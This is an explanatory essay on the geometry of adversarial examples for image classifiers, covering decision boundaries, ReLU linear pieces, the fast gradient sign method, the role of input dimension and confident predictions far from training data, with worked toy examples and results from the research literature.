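# Linear extrapolation, connected classification regions and the search for adversarial examples

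## What is an adversarial example, and what must a search for one find?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the standard case, someone takes a photograph that the model labels correctly and alters the pixel values by amounts a person can hardly notice. The model then gives it a different label, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now treats such inputs as a main class of attack on deployed models. NIST (2025) lists versions for text, audio, video and malware detection as well as images in its taxonomy of these attacks, and describes the available defences as mostly "empirical and limited in nature".

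Simple search methods easily find adversarial examples. Some explanations for this are geometric. They concern how a network's output changes as the input moves, and how inputs with the same label are arranged in input space.

### Images as points

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528. We can treat an image's numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. If each value lies between 0 and 1, the possible images fill a hypercube, a box whose edges all have length 1. Most points in the box look like static, and photographs occupy only a very thin part of it.

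A neural network classifier is a function that takes any point in this space and computes one score per class, called a logit. The class with the highest logit becomes the label. A further step converts the logits into probabilities, which are the source of the network's "confidence", but it never changes which class ranks first. Training adjusts the network's weights until it labels a large set of example images correctly, but the trained network assigns a label to every point in the box, including images that look like static. The set of all inputs with a given label is that label's classification region. The decision boundary is the surface where the two highest logits are equal, and the label changes across it.

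A perturbation is a vector that an attacker adds to an input. Its size depends on the norm. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, and the max norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Changing one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation of size 1 in both norms, but changing all 3,072 by 1/255 gives an L2 norm of about 0.22 and a max norm of only 0.004. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that common image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to change its answer over a perturbation with a smaller max norm than that.

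### The shortest way across

Two dimensions are enough to show what a search has to do. Take an "image" of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a classifier with the labels *bright* and *dark*. Let the logit for bright be 3x₁ + 4x₂ and the logit for dark be 3 everywhere. The difference between them is

F(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3,

which is positive where the label is bright, negative where it is dark, and zero along a straight line, the decision boundary.

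The image (0.6, 0.8) has F = 2, so its label is bright. The input gradient, the vector of rates at which F changes with each pixel, is (3, 4), and its length is 5. In Euclidean distance, the shortest way to make the label dark is to move directly against the gradient. This lowers F by 5 per unit of distance, so a move of length 0.4 brings F to zero at the point (0.36, 0.48). Moving slightly further makes the label dark. Under the max norm, the best move instead lowers both pixels by the same amount, about 0.29.

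*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) writes r(x) for the perturbation of smallest L2 norm that changes the label of x. This perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle wherever the boundary has a well-defined tangent, which it lacks at a sharp crease. If r(x) met the boundary at a slant, sliding its end point slightly along the boundary, towards the side where the angle is acute, would make it shorter, so it would not be the smallest. The gradient of F is also perpendicular to the boundary, because F is zero everywhere on it. So r(x) lines up with the gradient of F *at the boundary*.

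An attacker who knows the network can compute the gradient at the image, where the search starts. In the toy classifier this is the same as the gradient at the boundary, since the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, and a single division, 2/5, gives the exact distance to the boundary. In a real network the two gradients might point in quite different directions, and then the gradient at the image would be a poor guide to the boundary.

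An attacker usually needs only a perturbation that crosses the boundary within a chosen size limit, not r(x) itself. Some attacks also require a particular wrong label. Hard-label attacks use only the predicted label, without access to gradients or scores.

### Linear pieces are not classification regions

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes a positive number through unchanged (the unit is on) and replaces a negative one with zero (the unit is off). The rest of a plain ReLU network consists of weighted sums and added constants, so as long as the same units stay on, the whole network is one affine function, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. When a unit switches, the network changes to a different affine function, which meets the old one without a jump. The network is therefore made up of linear pieces. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) describes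 them as a division of the input space into convex polytopes, flat-sided bodies without dents, with one affine function on each.

The two-pixel classifier becomes a small ReLU network if we add two units:

F(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3 − 2·max(0, x₁ − 0.5) − 3·max(0, x₂ − 0.5).

The possible images form a square, with x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical axis. One unit switches at the vertical line through the middle of the square and the other at the horizontal line, so the lines divide the square into four pieces, and the network is linear on each piece.

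| Piece | F(x) | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|
| lower left | 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3 | (3, 4) |
| lower right | x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 | (1, 4) |
| upper left | 3x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 | (3, 1) |
| upper right | x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 | (1, 1) |

The decision boundary enters at the top edge near the left corner, drops steeply to the horizontal line, bends there and again at the vertical line, and leaves through the right edge a quarter of the way up. The picture now has four linear pieces, three straight stretches of boundary and two classification regions. The dark region is connected and wraps around the lower left corner. It is not convex, because (0.1, 0.95) and (0.95, 0.1) are both dark while the point halfway between them is bright.

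The bends also make linear extrapolation a poor guide to the distance to the boundary. At (0.6, 0.8) the gradient is now (1, 1) and F is 0.9, which gives an estimate of 0.64. An attacker who moves against the gradient crosses into the upper left piece, where F falls faster, and reaches the boundary after 0.39. The nearest point of the boundary is 0.35 away, in a direction that mostly changes the first pixel. So the gradient still leads to an adversarial example, but not the closest one.

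Trained networks have far more pieces, even in two dimensions. In *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023) counted them exactly for small networks with two inputs and two labels. Trained networks with two hidden layers of 10 units averaged about 190 linear pieces, and their boundaries averaged 43. With two layers of 30 units, on a harder task, the averages were about 1,915 and 377.

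Much of the literature calls the pieces "linear regions", but they are different from classification regions, and counting them cannot settle whether a classification region is connected. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with a network's depth, yet each class can still form one connected region because thousands of neighbouring pieces can share a label. A network with few pieces can also have a disconnected classification region. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) gives a network with only three linear pieces that solves the exclusive-or problem, in which opposite corners of a square share a label and adjacent corners differ. Any classifier that gets all four corners right must leave at least one label in separate parts within the square, because a path joining one pair of opposite corners would have to cross any path joining the other pair.

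### Scattered pockets or broad regions

Szegedy and colleagues found their adversarial examples by treating the search as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label chosen in advance, they looked for the perturbation r of smallest L2 norm such that x + r gets that label and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. A condition on the label is awkward for an optimiser, since labels change in jumps. They replaced it with a smooth penalty and minimised

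c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, wrong label),

where the loss is small when the network favours the chosen label, and the constant c sets the price of a longer perturbation. They repeated this for different values of c, using L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that builds up an estimate of curvature from successive gradients. The method can stop short of the true minimum on a function as irregular as a network's loss, so the lengths that it returns are upper limits on the smallest perturbation.

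The search succeeded on every network and every sample that Szegedy and colleagues studied. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a typical distortion of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise was much less damaging. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

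To account for both facts, they proposed that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of very low probability, which random sampling almost never hits, and that these pockets lie close to practically every image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. If this is right, a search succeeds only by reaching a rare and exact spot.

A year later, Jonathon Shlens and two contributors to that paper, Goodfellow and Szegedy, argued instead that if the network responds roughly linearly, the direction of a perturbation matters far more than its exact end point. Any perturbation that has a positive component along the gradient of the loss, and is long enough, will produce an adversarial example. They moved an MNIST digit along the direction given by the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that changes every pixel by the same amount, and plotted the logits along the way.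 The network misclassified the digit over long, unbroken stretches of that line.

That plot follows one digit along one line. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured breadth more directly by counting how many mutually perpendicular perturbations fool a network on the same image. For a fully connected MNIST network they found 44 on average, and random mixtures of these directions also fooled the network 99% of the time. For a convolutional network, the type more common in image recognition, the figures were 15 directions and 80%. Numbers this high would not be possible if the adversarial examples lay in an isolated pocket. But the perturbations were large, with an L2 norm of up to 5, or 0.18 per pixel when spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels. That is about three times the distortion in the 2013 experiments, so the result is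 weaker evidence about the immediate surroundings of an image.

The older view was right that adversarial examples are rare, but it seems to have been wrong that a search must land on an exact spot. Tramèr and colleagues also found the boundary much further away in random directions than in adversarial ones, which fits with random noise having little effect. A region can be broad and still be hard to hit by chance, and *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) lists both low probability and contiguity among the known properties of adversarial regions.

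### Four separate claims

The picture of broad regions close to every image combines several claims that need separate evidence. A network is locally linear to the extent that the input gradient at an image predicts the network's output over the short distance to its adversarial example. Linear extrapolation concerns inputs far from the training data, where the logits may keep rising or falling linearly and produce confident labels for static. Neither property implies the other. For example, a network could be highly nonlinear around its training images and linear everywhere else.

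A classification region is connected if a continuous path inside it joins any two of its points. In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, the later version of their 2017 paper, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report paths that suggest the regions of large image networks are connected. They contrast this with what they call the "common belief" that regions are disconnected and cluster around the data.

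The other three claims do not imply that the boundary is close to the image. If we lower the logit for dark in the first two-pixel classifier from 3 to 0.5, the classifier is still exactly linear, both near the image and far away, and both of its regions are still connected. But the distance from (0.6, 0.8) to the boundary grows from 0.4 to 0.9, so an attacker with a limit of 0.5 can no longer find an adversarial example.

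## Why can many tiny changes add up to a different answer?

An attacker may change every one of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour picture. Each change can be too small to see, yet together they can move a logit a long way if they all push it in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to explain adversarial examples in 2014. The arithmetic is exact for a linear classifier and at best approximate for a deep network.

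### The worst small change to a weighted sum

Suppose a classifier with two labels computes a single score, w·x + b. Here x is the image, w holds one weight for each of its n input values, b is a constant, and w·x is the sum of every input value multiplied by its weight. The score is the difference between the two logits, so its sign decides the label. An attacker adds a perturbation η whose max norm is at most ε. The new score is

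w·(x + η) + b = (w·x + b) + w·η.

The attacker's share, w·η, does not depend on the image. It is a sum of n terms, one per input value, and the choice made for one value has no effect on the other terms. A term is largest when the change has size ε and the same sign as the weight, and it then equals ε times the absolute weight. The perturbation that raises the score most is therefore

η = ε·sign(w),

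where sign(w) replaces each weight by +1 or −1. It shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn if m is the mean absolute weight. Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount. The max norm of η is ε however many inputs there are, but the shift grows in proportion to n.

If n = 150,528, every weight has size 0.01, and ε is 1/255 (one brightness step), the shift is about 5.9. Changing each value by one brightness step is therefore enough to move the score from −2.95 (95% confidence in one label) to +2.95 (95% confidence in the other).

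If a coin toss decides the sign of each change, most of the terms cancel, and the sum has a standard deviation of εm√n, or about 0.015. A shift of that size changes a confidence of 95% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. This random perturbation has the same max norm and L2 norm as the aligned one and differs only in its pattern of signs, but the aligned one has about 388 (√n) times the effect.

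The calculation assumes that the classifier spreads its weight evenly over the inputs. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) point out in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* that this assumption matters a lot. If w has an L2 norm of 1, the sum of its absolute weights can range from 1, when a single input carries all the weight, to √n, when all the weights have the same size. In the example, replacing the 150,528 small weights with one weight of 3.88 would keep the L2 norm the same. The worst change of one brightness step would then shift the score by only 0.015, no more than a random change does. Weight distributions between these two extremes give less protection. Nayebi and Ganguli drew random weight vectors with 20,000 entries from distributions with increasingly extreme values. The smallest perturbation that fooled the classifier, relative to the size of the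 input values, became larger than with Gaussian weights, but by just under 40% at most.

### Random noise and the worst case

If we measure perturbations by Euclidean length, the spread of the weights no longer matters. The best direction is along w, perpendicular to the boundary, and the factor of √n comes from the geometry of random directions. Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance r from an image. A step in a random direction in n dimensions typically has only about 1/√n of its length along the perpendicular, so it must be about r√n long to cross the boundary.

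Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this for affine classifiers with any number of labels and extended the result to boundaries whose curvature is small compared with 1/r. For a typical photograph in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, the factor is close to 400. An image can therefore lie very near the boundary and still keep its label under heavy noise. Szegedy and colleagues proposed rare pockets to explain this combination, but a single flat boundary also produces it.

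They also studied an attacker who must stay within a randomly chosen k-dimensional subspace but can pick the best perturbation inside it. That perturbation must be about √(n/k) times as long as the shortest possible one. If k is 1% of n, the factor is only 10, and a perturbation ten times as large as an invisible one might still be hard to notice. So an attacker needs control over only a small share of the available directions.

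Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four networks, two small ones for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones for ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. They varied k from n down to n/100. On average, the measured length was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted length. In a demonstration, they restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. This allowed only about one dimension for every 228 in the image, but a combination that a viewer could not see still changed the network's answer.

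The smallest case in those averages uses a hundredth of the dimensions, which is still far more than a single random direction, where the condition on curvature is strictest. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) studied noise directly and found that, for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights, the noise needed to change the label again scales as √n times the distance to the boundary. The predicted bounds agreed well with measurements on deep image classifiers.

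### From a linear score to the fast gradient sign method

A deep network does not compute a single weighted sum, but we can approximate it by one near a given image. Let J(x) be the loss, which is large when the network's output fits the correct label badly, and let g be the input gradient of the loss at x. For a small perturbation,

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g·η.

The right-hand side has the same form as the linear score, with g in place of w. The same reasoning picks out the worst perturbation within max norm ε:

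η = ε·sign(g).

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Computing g takes one pass of backpropagation, the procedure that supplies gradients during training, so FGSM needs far less computation than the L-BFGS search. For a linear classifier with two labels, FGSM is exact because the loss rises whenever the score moves towards the wrong label. For a deep network, how well it works depends on whether g still predicts changes in the loss at distance ε.

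Goodfellow and colleagues had reason to expect neural networks to behave almost linearly, because engineers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. Examples include maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums, and ReLUs. Even in older networks built from units with S-shaped response curves, designers tune the weights so that the units operate mostly on the steep, nearly straight part of the curve.

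These were the first results, from small networks without any defence:

| Model | Images | ε | Error after FGSM | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax (linear, ten labels) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

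Before the attack, the logistic regression had an error rate of 1.6%. Nayebi and Ganguli later found a similar result on MNIST with three ordinary networks, whose accuracy fell from 97.6–99.35% to 0–5.62% at ε = 0.25.

An ε of 0.25 is about 64 brightness steps per pixel, which is not tiny, and over a digit's 784 pixels it adds up to an L2 norm of 7. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the choice because MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits. That is a fair reason to call the network's answers mistakes, but the MNIST figures do not show that invisible changes are enough to alter an answer. The evidence for that in the 2014 work is a single ImageNet photograph, which GoogLeNet mislabelled after a change of 0.007 per value.

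They also took the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence that networks are close to linear. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because FGSM uses only a direction from the linear approximation and the attacker chooses the step size. In the two-pixel ReLU network, moving against the gradient led across the boundary, although the linear estimate of the distance was far too high. The method needs a gradient that points roughly the right way, and checking whether the gradient also predicts the right distance takes a separate measurement.

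Other experiments from 2014 fit the linear account more specifically. One used a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored centre, so it behaves quite unlike a weighted sum. FGSM at ε = 0.25 still made the network wrong on 55.4% of digits, but its mean confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. If deep networks resemble a linear classifier fitted to the same data, the two should make the same mistakes. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples against a maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier, which is linear, and an RBF network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF and maxout networks, the figure was 54.3%.

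They also trained maxout networks on digits with random noise, which either added or subtracted ε at each pixel or changed each pixel by an amount drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε. FGSM still produced error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% respectively, about the same as without the noise. We would expect this because the random signs tend to cancel, so the noise hardly ever moves the image in the direction that the attack uses and gives the network almost no training against it.

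### Does the ordinary score grow as well?

A label changes only if the attacker's shift, w·η, outweighs the image's original score, w·x. The formula εmn gives only the shift. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that w·x is also a sum of n terms. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image gets larger, both w·x and w·η grow in proportion to n, and the ratio between them stays the same.

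They tested this by training a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places a flat boundary as far as it can from the training examples, to tell 3s from 7s. They enlarged the digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels by interpolation, which multiplied the number of inputs by 51, and added a little noise to both versions. The error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. To make the classifier mislabel 99% of the digits, they needed perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, that is 0.16 per pixel in both cases. If higher dimension alone made the classifier more fragile in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs, the large images would have needed only about 0.02 per pixel.

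Tanay and Griffin also showed that a classifier can be linear and have 10,000 inputs without having adversarial examples. Their images have 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random static, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned weights near zero for the left half and equal weights for the right. Changing an image from the black class to lower the classifier's score for that class turns the right half from black through grey to white. By the time the classifier is confident in the new label, a person would agree with it.

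Whether a tiny change can flip the answer depends on how well the image's differences from the boundary match the signs of the weights. With the earlier weights, suppose the boundary passes through a uniform mid-grey picture, and every value in our image differs from mid-grey by 0.25, some upwards and some downwards. If the direction of the difference matches the sign of the weight at every value, the score is 376, and the attacker needs ε = 0.25 to cancel it, which turns the whole image mid-grey. If the match is no better than chance, the score is typically around 1, and changing each value by a sixth of a brightness step cancels it.

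Between these extremes, suppose 51% of the values match and 49% do not. The score is then about 7.5, which means a confidence above 99.9%, yet ε = 0.005, little more than one brightness step, is enough to bring the score to zero. A linear classifier can have very high confidence because of a slight agreement spread over a huge number of pixels, and tiny changes to those pixels can cancel that agreement.

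Dimension therefore matters if weights and images match less closely as images grow. Enlarging images by interpolation does not weaken the match, as long as the classifier learns an enlarged copy of its old weights, because each matching pixel becomes a patch of matching pixels. The support vector machine learned roughly such a copy.

### What happens to gradients in larger networks

Deep networks begin training with random weights, and there the agreement does weaken. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) worked out the consequences in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Programmers normally set the initial weights of a unit with n inputs to a typical size of 1/√n, which keeps its output at about the same size however many inputs it has. The worst perturbation then shifts the output by about ε × n × 1/√n = ε√n. In the 2014 argument, the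 shift grew in proportion to n because the size of the weights was held fixed. With the usual weights the shift grows more slowly, but this time the ordinary score does not grow.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same rule holds at the start of training for a broad class of ReLU networks, including fully connected and convolutional ones, almost regardless of their layout. The proof assumes that the weights are independent and that about half the units are off. It does not cover residual networks, which add a layer's input back to its output. Training makes the weights depend on one another and on the data, so the proof alone cannot show that a trained network is fragile.

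In experiments, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the sum of the absolute entries of the input gradient still grew in proportion to √n. The share of images whose classification an attack could change also rose with image size, although accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. The attack took repeated gradient steps and changed each pixel value by at most 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of a brightness step. With adversarial training, which penalises large gradients, the dependence on image size weakened as the penalty grew and eventually disappeared, but accuracy fell somewhat.

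Enlarging images by copying or interpolating pixels adds no information, yet the ordinary deep networks were more fragile on enlarged images, while the linear classifier was not. Both outcomes are possible because different weights can give the same output on real images but respond differently to an attack. Suppose two copies of one pixel have weights of 0.5 and −0.4. The copies are equal on every real image, so they act like a single pixel with a weight of 0.1. But an attacker can move them in opposite directions and change the output by 0.9 for each unit that each copy moves. Two weights of 0.05 would give the same output on every training example, but the attacker could change it by only 0.1. Training that keeps weights small favors this second pair, while a network that starts from random weights may keep the initial differences between them. Tanay and Griffin call the general effect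 boundary tilting, in which the boundary leans along directions where the data hardly vary.

One observation by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues supports this reading. During training, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on test images, and the gap widened with √n. Away from the training images, the networks seem to keep some properties of their random initialization.

Later experiments have mostly found that larger inputs make networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) reports on networks that tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. Vulnerability increased with resolution, although the intrinsic dimension of the data (the number of independent ways the images vary) stayed nearly constant. Padding small pictures of digits and clothes with grey pixels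 had a similar effect. Because the padding is the same in every picture, it cannot help to classify them, so it is hard to attribute the added vulnerability to the content of the images.

The largest of these tests is by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. They considered enlarged MNIST digits too simple to settle the question, so they reduced high-resolution pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They attacked 192 networks, combining these four sizes with three sets of pictures, four types of network and four ways of training or defending them. Larger images generally needed less distortion per pixel. For a residual network with adversarial training on pictures of vegetable seeds, the distortion needed to change the network's answer for 90% of the images fell from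 about 4 brightness steps per value at the smallest size to 1.7 at the largest.

That is a drop by a factor of 2.4, whereas the √n rule for untrained networks would give 6.25. The comparison is also harder to interpret than one with copied pixels, because a larger photograph contains real extra detail and most of the networks were pretrained on ImageNet. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the images or the design of the networks. On enlarged CIFAR-10 images, the effect disappears under strong adversarial training, which suggests that, at least there, it comes from the way networks learn.

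### What is left of the linear explanation

When a score depends on many small weights, n in total, a perturbation that matches their signs has about √n times the effect of random noise of the same size. Measurements on deep networks agree well with the corresponding rule for distances. This explains why passing a noise test is weak evidence of safety against an attacker, and why one gradient is often enough to find a direction that works.

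Linearity and a large number of inputs are not enough to produce adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that "a simple linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has sufficient dimensionality", which is true only if "can" means that some such models have them, not that all do. The black-and-white images have many dimensions but no adversarial examples. The 3s and 7s are misclassified only after changes of about 0.16 per pixel, which are plainly visible and, according to Tanay and Griffin, look like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. A change of 0.007 per pixel was enough to make GoogLeNet misclassify an image. Both classifiers add up many small contributions, so linearity does not explain such a large gap between them. The gap has to come from what the classifiers have learned, particularly how much of their sensitivity lies in directions along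 which real images hardly differ.

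## What does a network predict far from its training data?

Training adjusts a network's output at the training images and, indirectly, at inputs that resemble them. As an input moves away from all of these in a straight line, a ReLU network's logits eventually change linearly. Goodfellow and colleagues used this linear extrapolation to explain why networks give confident labels to meaningless noise. It is less clear how well it also explains adversarial examples, because they lie close to real images.

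### The last linear piece on a ray

A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, because its finitely many units have finitely many on-off patterns. Each piece is convex, so a straight line that leaves a piece never returns to it. A ray therefore crosses between pieces only finitely many times and then stays in a single piece, where every logit is an affine function of the distance travelled.

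Take a network with one input, x, and two labels, A and B, whose training data lie between 0 and 3. Let the logit for A minus the logit for B be

F(x) = −1 + 2·max(0, x − 1) − 1.5·max(0, x − 2).

This gap is −1 up to x = 1, rises at a rate of 2 until x = 2, and rises at a rate of 0.5 after that. No unit switches again, so the gap is 0.5x beyond x = 2. With two labels, the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, gives A a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−F)). This confidence is 82% at x = 3, the edge of the data, 99.3% at x = 10, and 99.995% at x = 20, although the network has never had a training example near 20. To the left of x = 1, both units are off and the gap stays at −1, so the confidence in B stays at 73% however far left x is.

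Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the right-hand side of this example is typical. On each linear piece, the logits have the form Vx + a, where each row of V is the input gradient of one class's logit. If no piece has two identical rows in its V, then for almost every input x, the network's confidence on the scaled input αx tends to 1 as α grows.

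The proof uses the last piece that the ray from the origin through x enters, where the logit that increases fastest outgrows all the others at a steady rate. The word "almost" excludes directions in which two logits tie for the fastest growth. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with ReLU or leaky ReLU units and the usual kinds of pooling. The left side of the toy network breaks the condition on V because both logits have the same gradient there. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine this happening in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only increases the α needed.

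The theorem does not directly apply to images, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. To measure how much scaling the effect needs, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of uniform random noise by increasing factors until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of house numbers. They then brought the scaled images back into the permitted range by setting every value above 1 to exactly 1. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still received more than 95% confidence, so the limits on pixel values give little protection. But these images are a narrow sample of those the range allows. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values are set to 1, and most of the pictures are nearly white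 with dark specks.

### What training adds to the architecture

The argument from finitely many pieces does not show where the last piece begins. A network could keep bending for a million units beyond its data before becoming straight. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes what an architecture can represent from what gradient descent converges to. Its example is a sawtooth with fifty teeth. A ReLU network can represent all fifty exactly, but if the training data cover only three, the trained network does not reproduce the other forty-seven.

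In a small experiment, networks with 12 hidden units were trained to fit the curve x² using between 5 and 150 sample points. With more data, the number of bends in the networks' output hardly changed, from 10 to 12, but the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052 because the bends were in better places. Outside the range of the data, the network has no information about where a bend should go.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that under certain assumptions the straightening comes quickly. Take a direction v, and compare the outputs at the points tv and (t + h)v. The average slope between them,

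[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h,

approaches a constant that depends on the training data and on v. To bring the difference below ε, it is enough for t to be of order 1/ε, so doubling the distance from the origin halves the bound on the remaining difference.

The theorem covers networks with two layers of weights, trained with squared loss in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns by infinitely small gradient steps. Training then gives the same result as kernel regression, an older method whose solution has an explicit formula. The theorem does not follow from the earlier argument, which requires the network to have a finite number of pieces, because an infinitely wide network does not.

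Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks with various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. They fitted straight lines to the predictions just outside the data, and R², the share of the variation that a line accounts for, was always above 0.99. This is weaker evidence of straightness than it seems, because even the curve x² scores 0.993 between x = 1 and x = 2. But as the theorem predicts, the networks failed to continue quadratic, cosine or square-root functions beyond the data. They did continue linear functions, provided that the training data covered enough directions. All these networks predicted a number, whereas classifiers normally train with a different loss, so the rate in the theorem does not automatically carry over to them.

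For networks with a single input, we know exactly which straight line a preference for small weights selects. Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, studied the networks with one hidden layer that fit every data point with the smallest weights. Beyond the data on either side, such a network continues the line through the two nearest data points. If the data are the values −1, −1, 1 and 1.5 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the only such function is the toy network's F, which is constant to the left of the data and has slope 0.5 everywhere to the right. Hanin leaves open whether gradient descent finds these solutions.

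Training can also delay the growth in confidence, but it can prevent it only by breaking the condition on V. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence to noise images and to all inputs within a max-norm distance of 0.3 from them. On MNIST, the scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵. On CIFAR-100, it stayed at 9.9. In every case, a large enough factor produced 99.9% confidence, consistent with the theorem.

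### Noise images and radial basis functions

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a linear model makes its most extreme predictions far from the data, so a large random input is enough to produce a confident mistake. They drew 10,000 images of 784 values each from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and gave them to classifiers trained on MNIST. None of these images shows a digit, so they counted any probability above 0.5 as an error.

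| Classifier | Noise images with a confident label | Mean confidence in those labels |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Softmax (linear) | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The last row comes from a separate test with 1,000 noise images in the CIFAR-10 format. In both tests, the false positives were spread very unevenly across the classes. The MNIST maxout network classified 45.3% of its false positives as 5 and none as 8, while the CIFAR-10 network classified about half of its false positives as frogs and none as aeroplanes. This is consistent with a few logits having the steepest slopes in most directions.

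Part of the confidence probably comes from the size of the noise. About two thirds of the values drawn from this distribution lie outside the range from 0 to 1, and a typical noise image has an L2 norm of 28, the same as a completely white picture. Hein and colleagues used noise that stays within this range and is smoothed into larger blotches. Their ordinary MNIST network had a mean confidence of 46% on this noise, compared with 99% on real digits. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 82.5% and 94.9%. Noise of normal brightness therefore produces confident answers less reliably. But when a gradient search could change each noise image by up to 0.3 in the max norm, the mean confidence rose to nearly 100% on all four data sets.

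The RBF network made no such errors. Each of its units computes something like exp(−γr²), where r is the distance from the input to the unit's stored centre and γ sets how fast the response falls. The response therefore fades to practically zero far from the centre, whereas a ReLU responds to every input on one side of a plane, and more strongly the further the input is from that plane.

Hein and colleagues gave this a precise form for RBF networks with softmax. Suppose each logit is a weighted sum of such units, with one unit centred on each training point. For any two classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let S be the largest such total. With K classes, every class receives a probability within ε of 1/K as soon as the squared distance to the nearest training point is at least

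(1/γ) · log( S / log(1 + Kε) ).

For ten classes, with γ = 1, S = 100 and ε = 0.01, that distance is about 2.6. Beyond it, every class has a probability between 9% and 11%. Increasing S to 10,000 increases the distance only to about 3.4, because the distance depends on the logarithm of S.

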